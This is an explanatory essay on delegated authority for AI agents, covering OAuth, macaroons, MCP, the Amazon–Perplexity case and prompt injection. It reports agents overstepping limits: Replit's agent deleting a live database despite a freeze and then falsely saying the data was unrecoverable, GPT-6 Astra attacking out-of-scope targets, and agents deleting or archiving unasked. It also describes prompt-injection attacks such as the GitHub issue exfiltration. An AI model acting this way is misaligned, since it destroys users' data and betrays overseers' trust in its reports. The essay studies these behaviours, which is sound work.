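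Amazon relied on the same law when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user tells the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
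4. Her own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to have Comet send a text label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

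In March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook and concentrated on whether it was authorised.

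Perplexity argues that people may choose who acts for them. Customer Experience Dive quotes the company's complaint that Amazon doesn't believe in a customer's right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to the browser function that fills in a payment address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The judges were concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

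Amazon argues that the store belongs to Amazon and that Perplexity's servers decide what the assistant does there. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method for the customer. Its spokesperson later compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Both companies have money at stake. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity has said agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

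In comments added to McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that services need a legal right to refuse visitors in order to fend off attacks, but he expects them to overuse it. If websites could forbid access by contract at will, people would risk legal trouble through ordinary browsing. He also asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, who now count as the ones accessing Amazon.

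On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, arguing that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords. In the most recent ruling, on about 1 December, the district judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*,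 2026).

The courts have not decided that a user's grant binds a service that objects. The August ruling concerned who accessed Amazon, under one federal law and a similar Californian one, and it might not cover a product whose maker's servers contact the store directly. The judges noted that Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service. Such contract claims can succeed. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA against hiQ, a company that collected public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

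### Speaking as the user and speaking for the user

A service can tell a user's programs apart if each program makes requests under its own name and shows that the user authorised it. Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber worked out a logic for this in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). In their notation, "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement or request s, for example by signing it with a cryptographic key. The relation "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, has the following effect:

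if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

A user's key speaks for her, so a service can treat a request signed with the key as hers. She can also make the assistant speak for her by stating that it does. She can put this statement in a signed certificate with an expiry date, and the assistant can then sign requests with its own key and never needs her password.

But the plain relation gives the assistant far too much. If it says "delete message 118", the mail service concludes that the user says "delete message 118". Despite the name of the relation, the assistant is now speaking *as* the user. Lampson and colleagues therefore define two compound principals that keep both names:

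- *Assistant quoting user*, written assistant | user, makes a request when the assistant says that the user says something. This is only the assistant's claim, and the user may never have said it.
- *Assistant for user* makes a request when the assistant quotes the user and she has also delegated to it. To delegate, she signs a statement that the assistant, when quoting her, speaks for this compound principal.

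The mail service can put "assistant for user" on its access list with permission to read but not delete, while the user keeps both permissions. For the converter, the principal would be "converter for (assistant for user)", so the request identifies every party in the chain.

Deciding what each combination may do is difficult. The user knows which invoices she wants converted, but she is unlikely to write an access-list entry for a converter the assistant has just picked. A general entry, such as "any program acting for this user may read her mail", would save her the trouble but allow much more than the task requires. Lampson later added a subject to the "speaks for" relation, so that A speaks for B only about certain matters. The delegation itself then includes the limit, as it does with most tokens.

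### Scopes and bearer tokens

OAuth 2.0, published in 2012, is the standard behind most "Allow" screens on the web. When the user connects the assistant to her mail, the following happens:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the mail service's authorization server, which issues the tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants. A *scope* is the set of operations and objects that a token covers.
2. She logs in there, sees the list and clicks "Allow". The assistant never sees her password.
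3. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the assistant trades it for an *access token*. It often also gets a *refresh token*, with which it can obtain new access tokens later without asking her.
4. The assistant sends the access token with every request, and the mail service checks its scope and expiry date.

The mail service can now distinguish the assistant from the user, and she can cut off the assistant without changing her password. But the service's developers define the scopes long before she has a task. The service may offer "read mail", but it won't have a scope for "read the June invoices". Google Drive has a scope that comes closer to designation, since it covers only the files that an app created or that the user picked for it.

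If the assistant passes its access token to the converter, the converter can read the whole mailbox, and the mail service attributes the converter's requests to the assistant. An ordinary OAuth token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it, so the service can't detect that the token was handed over or stolen.

The breach of Drift in August 2025 showed that tokens stolen from one program can expose the accounts of many of its customers. Drift was a chat tool for company websites, owned by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. According to Salesloft's investigation, attackers had access to its code repositories between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers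 used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and at least 18 August, and that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Salesforce customers had approved Drift long before, so the attackers didn't need to break into Salesforce or get past the customers' login checks. They searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Customers and staff had pasted these tokens into support cases. Permission to read support records had therefore become potential authority over other systems, and nobody would have seen this by looking at Drift's scopes.

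Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known thefts. Most of the delay was in noticing the attack, but revocation can also be slow for technical reasons. Many services check only an access token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the server that issued it, so the token keeps working until it expires even if the user has withdrawn the grant. A service can avoid this by checking every request with the issuer, but that adds traffic and makes the service fail whenever the issuer is down. Short-lived access tokens are the usual compromise, but they don't help much if the thief also has the refresh token.

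Okta, another Drift customer, reported that attempts to use its stolen token had failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. *Holder-bound* tokens generalise this protection by requiring the client to prove with each request that it has a particular secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. But a program that legitimately holds a token can still use it for the wrong request. Gallo (2026) notes in *Proof-of-Continuity* that holder binding establishes who is using a token, but not that the use follows from the request the program is working on.

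### Exchanging a token at each step

In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues standardised a way for a program in the middle of a chain to get a token of its own. The assistant calls the converter with a token. The converter sends this token to the authorization server as evidence of the user's grant (the *subject token*), usually along with another that identifies the converter itself (the *actor token*), and names the service and scope it wants. If the server's policy allows the exchange, it issues a new token, which might contain the following:

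```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "read-attachments",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "converter",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the subject, the person whose rights apply. The token works only at the mail service ("aud", for audience) and has one scope. It expires in September 2026, at the time "exp" gives in seconds since 1970. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, the converter, and the inner "act" identifies the previous actor, the assistant.

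The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation much as Lampson and colleagues do. Without the "act" part, the mail service could not tell the converter from the user. With it, the service can apply the user's rights, check that it accepts this converter, and record both names.

The standard requires the service to base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level contents, and to treat the record of earlier actors as information only. The mail service can record that the request came through the assistant, but can't refuse it for that reason. The authorization server could refuse during the exchange, when it decides whether this converter may act on a token that came from this assistant. This only works if the server can identify both programs, which is reasonable to assume within one company but not across several.

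Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks from one step to the next. The standard suggests limiting scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but it leaves the policy to whoever runs the authorization server. And it doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the user disconnects the assistant a minute after the exchange, the converter's token may remain valid until it expires, unless the server's operators have added a way to pass the revocation on.

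### Macaroons

The assistant knows that the converter needs two particular messages, but with token exchange it depends on an authorization server whose scopes may be too coarse to express this. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons* (2014), designed a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. (The name is a play on browser cookies.)

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, HMAC(k, m), which turns a key k and a message m into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code. Without the key, it is infeasible to produce the right code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The mail service has a secret root key K. It gives the assistant a macaroon with an identifier, "grant 4071: read this user's mail", and the code

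s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Before passing the macaroon on, the assistant adds two restrictions (called *caveats* in the paper) and computes a new code for each:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only messages 118 and 121")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only before 18:00 on 30 June")

The converter receives the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the converter requests message 118, the mail service recomputes the three codes in order, starting from K, and compares the last one with s₂. If they match, the service checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

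The converter can add a third restriction, because it has s₂ and can use it as the next key. It can't remove the time limit, because it would have to present s₁, which it can't get from s₂ without reversing the hash. If it changes the text of a restriction, the service's final code won't match. Adding a line such as "all messages allowed" doesn't help either, because the service requires every restriction to hold.

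These limits apply only to the copy that the assistant passes on. The assistant still has s₀ and can read all the user's mail, so narrowing the converter's copy doesn't protect her if someone breaks into the assistant, as happened with Drift. A macaroon is normally also a bearer token, but a holder can easily add an expiry time. The assistant can therefore make a separate macaroon for each job and set it to expire within minutes, so anyone who steals one from the converter gets very little.

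The mail service also has to be able to interpret each restriction. If it doesn't recognise "only messages 118 and 121", it must refuse the request, since ignoring the restriction would widen the grant. So services and their clients still have to agree on a vocabulary for restrictions, though it can be much more detailed than a short list of scopes.

A restriction can also depend on another party. The assistant could add the condition that the user's employer confirm she still works there. The converter would then need to get a second macaroon from the employer and present both. If the employer's macaroons last only a few minutes, the converter loses access soon after she leaves the company, without anyone having to find and revoke its token.

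Macaroons are weaker as a record of who made a request. The assistant could add the line "for the converter", but the codes don't establish who wrote it, because anyone who held the macaroon at that point could have added it. Unless the restrictions require some form of authentication, the mail service can establish little more than that somebody made the request under grant 4071.

### The transitive access problem

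In *Solving the Transitive Access Problem for the Services Oriented Architecture*, Alan Karp and Jun Li (2010) consider cases where one service has to call another to fulfil a request. They found that existing systems could often provide the function or the security that people wanted, but not both. They attribute this to access decisions based on the requester's identity.

If the mail service decides by the converter's identity, it refuses the request, because the converter has no right to the user's mail. An administrator could give the converter standing permission to read the user's mailbox, but then any other customer of the converter could name message 118 and get a PDF of it, making the converter a confused deputy. If the converter logs in as the user instead, it gets the message but also access to everything else she has. Karp and Li propose letting users and programs delegate the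 authorisations themselves. The user passes the assistant a right to certain messages, the assistant passes part of that right to the converter, and the mail service checks the right that arrives with the request.

| What the converter presents | Does it get the invoice? | What else it could do | What the mail service can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, with no permission | No | Nothing | Converter |
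| Its own identity, with a standing permission | Yes | Read any of her mail, including for strangers | Converter |
| The user's password | Yes | Anything she could do | User |
| Signed statements ("converter for assistant for user") | If the access list has an entry for it | Whatever the entry allows | All three |
| The assistant's OAuth token | Yes | Whatever the assistant may do | User and assistant |
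| An exchanged token | If the authorization server permits it | Read other attachments until the token expires | All three |
| A macaroon with two restrictions | Yes | Read one other message until the deadline | The grant, but not reliably the converter |

The macaroon is closest to Karp and Li's remedy and gives the converter the least authority, while token exchange leaves better records. A system could combine them by having the assistant restrict a macaroon to requests that the converter signs with its own key. With Close's web-keys, the assistant would send the converter the secret addresses of the two messages. Close calculates that with 64 random bits in each address, a million addresses in use and one guess per millisecond, an attacker would need 292 years for an even chance of finding one. But the recipient of a web-key can't add a restriction to it without the service's help, and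 the address can leak into logs or, with careless design, to other websites.

Gallo argues that even a well-restricted token leaves a gap. A busy converter holds tokens from thousands of customers. If a bug or a malicious request makes it pick the wrong one, the mail service sees a valid token and hands over the wrong person's invoice. Gallo would therefore have the system carry the origin of each request along with its authority. If C₀ is the authority that the user selects for a task and Cᵢ is what reaches step i, two conditions must hold at every step:

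1. Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no step can have more authority than the one before it.
2. Step i + 1 can prove that it continues step i of the same request.

It follows that Cₙ ⊆ C₀, so no program in the chain can use a right that the user didn't select at the start. The first condition is attenuation, which macaroons already enforce. The second would stop the converter from using one customer's token on another customer's request.

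It is hard to tell how much this adds in practice. Gallo's preprint leaves the method of proving the link to a separate design and assumes that nobody can forge it. The first condition also looks like the intersection rule, which would have prevented Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics. Gallo allows for this by letting C₀ include effects that the user may cause but may not carry out directly. Someone then has to list these effects in advance, and too generous a list would bring back the old problem. The conditions also don't restrict what a program does within C₀, so the converter, which may read message 118 for this task, could keep a copy.

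Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation chains can also branch and merge when several agents work together. If the converter combines invoices from two colleagues' mailboxes into one PDF, it is acting for both of them, but a token with one subject can't name both. The converter would need a token from each colleague and would have to use the right one for each mailbox. Even then, the storage service might receive only one of the two names with the PDF.

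### What MCP requires between an agent and its tools

Using a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) usually involves at least two steps. The agent's software calls an MCP server, which may then call another service, such as a mail provider. The 25 November 2025 version of MCP's authorization specification builds on OAuth and focuses on the first step.

Authorization is optional in MCP. If a server reached over the web uses it, the server must publish which authorization server issues its tokens. The agent's software must name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for a different service. These rules prevent a malicious server from using the tokens it receives at other services. The specification also lets a server reply that a token's scope is insufficient, so the agent can start with a narrow scope and ask the user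 for more when needed.

The most important rule for chains is that an MCP server must not forward the token it received to the next service, a practice called *token passthrough*. To call the mail provider, the server must use a separate token issued for that provider. If the mail provider accepted forwarded tokens, it would be accepting tokens that weren't meant for it, and it couldn't tell the MCP server from the agent.

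The specification leaves the contents of this second token largely open. The MCP server might send the user through another "Allow" screen, exchange the first token for one that names both her and the server, or use a single company account that can read everyone's mail. All three comply with the ban on passthrough. With the company account, the mail provider can tell that the request came from the MCP server but can't check whether this particular user was entitled to the message. The MCP server has to make that check itself, and if it makes a mistake it becomes a confused deputy. An optional extension for companies uses token exchange to let an employer's login system control which MCP servers its staff can connect to, but this too mainly concerns the first step.

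The core specification leaves other choices to implementers. It provides a way to request scopes but doesn't define any, so one server may have a scope for each tool and another a single scope for all of them. It recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require holder-bound ones, so a stolen token usually works for the thief, as Drift's did. It also doesn't require that each step pass on less authority than it received, or that the last service receive a record of whose request started the chain.

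These rules do not cover servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the agent directly. Under the specification, such servers should take their credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. In practice, the credential is often a long-lived key in a configuration file.

Surapani and colleagues think every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three across the whole chain. The methods for doing much of this existed well before agents did, but they only work if every service in the chain supports them. A mail assistant's author can restrict a macaroon to two messages, but if the mail provider accepts only OAuth tokens with a "read mail" scope,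 the converter will get a token for the whole mailbox or none.

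## Agents whose actions are chosen by a language model

The invoice converter and the revocable forwarder follow code written in advance. When such a program surprises its user, a programmer can trace the result back through the code to the input. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, contrasts such programs with agents, which receive a goal instead of a procedure and work out the steps themselves. Their actions therefore also depend on how the goal is worded, what they read along the way and which tools they have.

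If the mail assistant becomes an agent, it no longer needs a programmer's rule for recognising invoices, because a language model interprets the user's sentence "Save this month's invoices as PDFs in one folder". The user's grants stay as broad as before.

### One tool call in the invoice task

A language model produces only text (or similar output), so other software has to carry out the actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this software the *harness*. It turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and the agent repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes. The call that saves one PDF might come about like this:

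1. *Request.* The harness gives the model the user's sentence, together with standing instructions from the company that offers the assistant.
2. *Plan.* The model writes a plan: search the mailbox, open the likely messages, convert the attachments, save the results.
3. *Tool description.* The harness has also supplied a list of tools, each with a short description. The model picks "save_file" because its description says that it stores a document in the user's account.
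4. *Material read.* The mail search returns 14 messages, and the harness adds their text to the model's input.
5. *Arguments.* The model fills in the details of the call:

```
save_file(
  file   = "converted-118.pdf",
  folder = "Invoices",
  name   = "electricity-june.pdf"
)
```

6. *Credential.* The harness attaches the access token that the user granted months ago and sends the request. The storage service checks the token and saves the file.

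The storage service makes its check only at the last step. Because the token covers the whole storage account, the service would also accept a request for the wrong folder.

The user specified very few of these details. The model had to guess which of the 14 messages were invoices, which of two folders called "Invoices" she meant, and what to do if the folder already held a file with the same name. Conventional programs contain guesses too, but a programmer made them once, anyone with the code can read them, and they normally give the same result every time. An agent guesses again on each run. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so two users who ask for the same thing in different words may get different results.

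A human assistant who wasn't sure about the folder would probably say so. Dykstra points out that people hedge or ask when they reach the limits of their understanding, while current models write in about the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. The user may therefore have no sign of which details were guesses.

### Three parties in the author's place

With a conventional program, it is at least roughly clear who decides what it is meant to do. At least three parties share this role for an agent:

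- The *model developer* trains the model, which affects how readily the agent goes beyond a request or stops to ask.
- The *operator*, the company that offers the agent, writes the standing instructions, chooses the tools and decides which actions need the user's approval.
- The *tool writer* supplies both the tool's code and the description from which the model picks it.

These parties may not know one another. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and no model developer could have considered all of them.

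The question "Did the author intend it?" can therefore have three different answers for one action. The operator may also forbid something that the user wants. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*: a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. The customer does want the explanation, but the operator has told the agent to keep the algorithm secret.

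Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, provide some evidence of how much the operator's choices matter. They gave harmless tasks to several coding agents and counted the runs in which an agent did something outside the task's scope. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside the product Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands still completed more of the tasks across three models, 75% against 70% for Claude Code. Changing the model in Claude Code also changed the rate of out-of-scope actions, by up to 15.9 percentage points.

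### Instructions from strangers

In step 4 of the invoice task, text written by strangers goes into the same input as the user's request. If the agent treats any of that text as an instruction, this is called *prompt injection*, a term that dates from 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in his December 2025 article for the NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a language model score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him.

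Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a program treats data as a command. Website developers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. David C argues that nobody can do quite the same for a language model, because it has no separate place for data and only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Marking untrusted text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee that the model will not follow instructions in that text.

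In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each project there has a *repository*, which may be public or private, and anyone can post a problem report on a typical public one. In a test on their own repositories, the researchers posted a report on a public one that contained instructions for an agent. When the owner asked his agent to look through the open reports, it followed the instructions, collected information from his private repositories and published it in the public one. The MCP server that linked the agent to GitHub worked as its programmers intended, and the owner's token allowed every step because it covered both kinds of repository.

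A stranger can also gain authority over services unrelated to the task. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers combined two conventional security flaws with an attack on the agent's instructions. Under certain circumstances, they could control the computer the agent was using and act as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time.

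In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models in three harnesses, with each model at two levels of reasoning effort. Some tasks contained malicious text that either ordered the agent to exceed its instructions or misled it about what the user had authorised. The agents went beyond their authorisation in 17.6% of the runs on these tasks. A determined attacker could probably succeed more often, because the text was fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can reword it after each failure. David C expects that most attackers would have to do so.

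People other than the user can misdirect an assistant without meaning any harm. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. The usual input format has a single "user" role for everything a human says, so an assistant listening to a family conversation can mistake a relative's remark for its owner's instruction.

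### Whether the agent is a confused deputy

Many people in security describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, and Surapani and colleagues call it a variant in which content from a tool gains the user's authority. As with Hardy's compiler, a stranger supplies text and a program acts on it with permissions the stranger lacks. The usual objection to the comparison is that the compiler misused authority from Tymshare, while a hijacked agent often misuses the authority of the user it is working for.

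Siu and colleagues define the two problems separately. Let R be the set of permitted accesses. An action is the result of an indirect prompt injection, meaning one that reaches the agent through material it reads, if both of these conditions hold:

- the agent followed an instruction from a source outside the set of authenticated users and system processes
- the action does not serve the user's task

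An agent is a confused deputy if the user's own request leads it to a target such that

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The agent may read the personnel database, but the employee may not.

Under these conditions, the GitHub demonstration is a prompt injection but not a confused deputy, because the owner was entitled to read his own private repositories. It becomes a confused deputy if the test compares the agent's permissions with those of the stranger who wrote the report, because the agent had access to the private repositories and the stranger did not. The last column of this table uses that wider test, which is close to Karp's definition.

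| Case | Prompt injection, by Siu and colleagues' conditions | Confused deputy, by their condition | Agent uses its access on something chosen by a party with no right to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public report leads the agent to private repositories | Yes | No | Yes |
| An employee asks for everyone's salaries | No | Yes | Yes |
| A recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's cards to charge | No | No | Yes |
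| The agent reads the user's medical records to suggest recipes, with no outside prompting | No | No | No |

The recipe website is a variation on an example from Siu and colleagues. They consider the choice of card a violation because only the user should decide how she pays, even though buying the ingredients serves her task. But their formula requires every action to serve the task, and it accepts a stranger's instruction whenever the resulting action does so. Its condition on the source of instructions therefore excludes no additional actions, and the purchase is allowed unless their separate rule about data flows forbids it. This gap matters for invoices because a stranger properly supplies most of the details.

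The term "confused deputy" can still apply when a program misuses the user's own authority. In cross-site request forgery, the browser does this at the request of a hostile page, and Waterken treats that as the same problem as the compiler's. Whether the term applies should depend more on who requested the action than on whose authority the program used.

The remedy also depends on who counts as the requester. If an operator counts the user as the requester, the obvious rule is that the agent may do only what the user may do. This stops the employee from reading the salaries, but it doesn't protect the owner of the private repositories, whose permissions the stranger wanted to use. If the operator counts the stranger as the requester, the system has to recognise that the stranger's text caused the action. Hardy's compiler received the name of the debugging file as a separate argument, so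 its programmer could in principle tie that name to the user's rights. An agent receives all its inputs as one text, and its tool call doesn't record which part led to it. Siu and colleagues regard tracing a call back to the text that caused it as an open problem.

Capabilities don't remove the difficulty either. An agent that holds capabilities for several folders still picks one based on text, much like the deputy in Leslie's example that kept its capabilities in a table and let the client choose among them.

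David C accepts the comparison with a confused deputy but calls a language model "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can repair a conventional deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This worst case is in effect the arrangement-only bound, with the agent treated as a hostile program. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if designers can't tolerate the remaining risk.

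"Confused deputy" is a reasonable name for most prompt injection, since it describes one party benefiting from another's permissions. The name is less helpful for finding a fix, because the usual fixes depend on knowing which party is behind each request.

### Doing more than the user asked

Agents also depart from their users' wishes when nobody is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which a user named Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. She loses nothing she wanted to keep, but she had asked only for suggestions.

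Such a departure can be one of three kinds:

- *Misunderstanding:* the agent takes the request to mean something the user didn't intend.
- *Over-eagerness:* the agent understands the request but adds actions that nobody asked for or ruled out.
- *Disregard:* somebody has stated a limit, and the agent acts against it.

Emily can't tell from her mailbox whether her agent misread "suggest" as permission to tidy up, or understood her and did more than she asked anyway.

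Three sets of tests published in 2026 measured how often agents go too far, with very different results.

| Tests | What counts as going too far | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Changing things or reading sensitive files outside the scope of a coding task | About 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
| Zhang and colleagues | An action listed in advance as outside the user's instruction | 6,864 | 19.2% overall; 10.5% to 26.6% by configuration |
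| Cao and colleagues | Going beyond the data, tools, task or time that the job allows | 25,207 | 43% to 61% for the most capable models tested; 3% to 39% for the rest |

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, but they deliberately gave every task a tempting shortcut. They normally kept a task only if agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, as they acknowledge. Many of the limits were also unstated. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs, but it also looks through private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The manager would surely object, but in milder cases some users might consider the extra reading diligent.

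Cao and colleagues found at least one successful run without a violation for 86% of the tasks they analysed, so agents can't generally have broken the limits because the task required it. That may have been the reason in some of the remaining tasks. People who checked a random sample of 20 tasks judged that only 70% had a workable path within the limits.

The models that completed more tasks also tended to go too far more often. Llama 4 Maverick went too far in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of them, and an agent that does little has few chances to go too far. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since two models of the Qwen3.5 family went too far at similar rates (45% and 43%) although one was about a hundred times larger. The most common fault was collecting too much data early in the task. For the mail assistant, this would mean reading far more of the mailbox than it needs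 for the invoices, and its grant allows that.

Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and developed 286 tasks from them. Their results are probably closer to ordinary use, though they too chose situations that invite the fault. More reasoning barely helped. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. If agents mostly went too far because they had read the request carelessly, more reasoning should have reduced the rate, so this is mild evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause. (It is only mild, because a model can also reason its way to a wrong interpretation.)

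Everyday pressures in the task, with no attacker involved, caused the agents to go wrong in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user authorised. Emily's agent caused no obvious harm, so such training might not have prevented what it did.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking probably helps, since the simulated user in these tests refused every proposal that exceeded the instructions. But the agents decided when to ask, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks in which they asked. Real users may also stop reading such questions if they have to answer many of them, as with other approval prompts.

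Qu and colleagues tested directly whether it helps to state the limits. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, and ran them in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Scope stated | Scope left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder that contained some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of important passwords. The user did not specify what it could delete, and Claude Code deleted everything.

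Most of the excess in these scenarios disappeared once the agent had an explicit limit, which means the agents were mainly misjudging the limit or filling a gap and seldom defying an instruction. The size of the effect is less certain. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When the small test was repeated, MiniMax's rate without a stated scope was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

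### Crossing a stated limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent in writing not to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held more than 1,200 records about company executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

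Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's input. The database had no rule enforcing it, so it accepted the deletion command.

The agent may have disregarded the limit, which was explicit, or the instruction may have had little effect by the time it acted. Reid and colleagues note that language models can lose track of a task in long sessions. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" doesn't show which happened, because, as Dykstra warns, a model's explanation of its own action may not match the process that produced it.

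Text that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had such text when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release, in a simulated security exercise where certain targets were out of scope. AISI counted how often a model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against those targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

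Help Net Security also reports that AISI then tightened the instructions to permit only listed local systems as targets, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Misunderstanding can hardly explain those runs, and they are the clearest evidence of disregard among the cases here, although a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what determines its actions.

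Other runs are harder to classify. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person might also read such a reply as loose consent, so these runs are weaker evidence of disregard, though in some of them Astra had noted that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't show how often Astra knowingly crosses a stated limit, and that rate could be much lower.

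The rates also don't describe the product that customers use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The task was unusual because the agent's job was to attack systems, and only its choice of target was wrong. AISI still thinks it is possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

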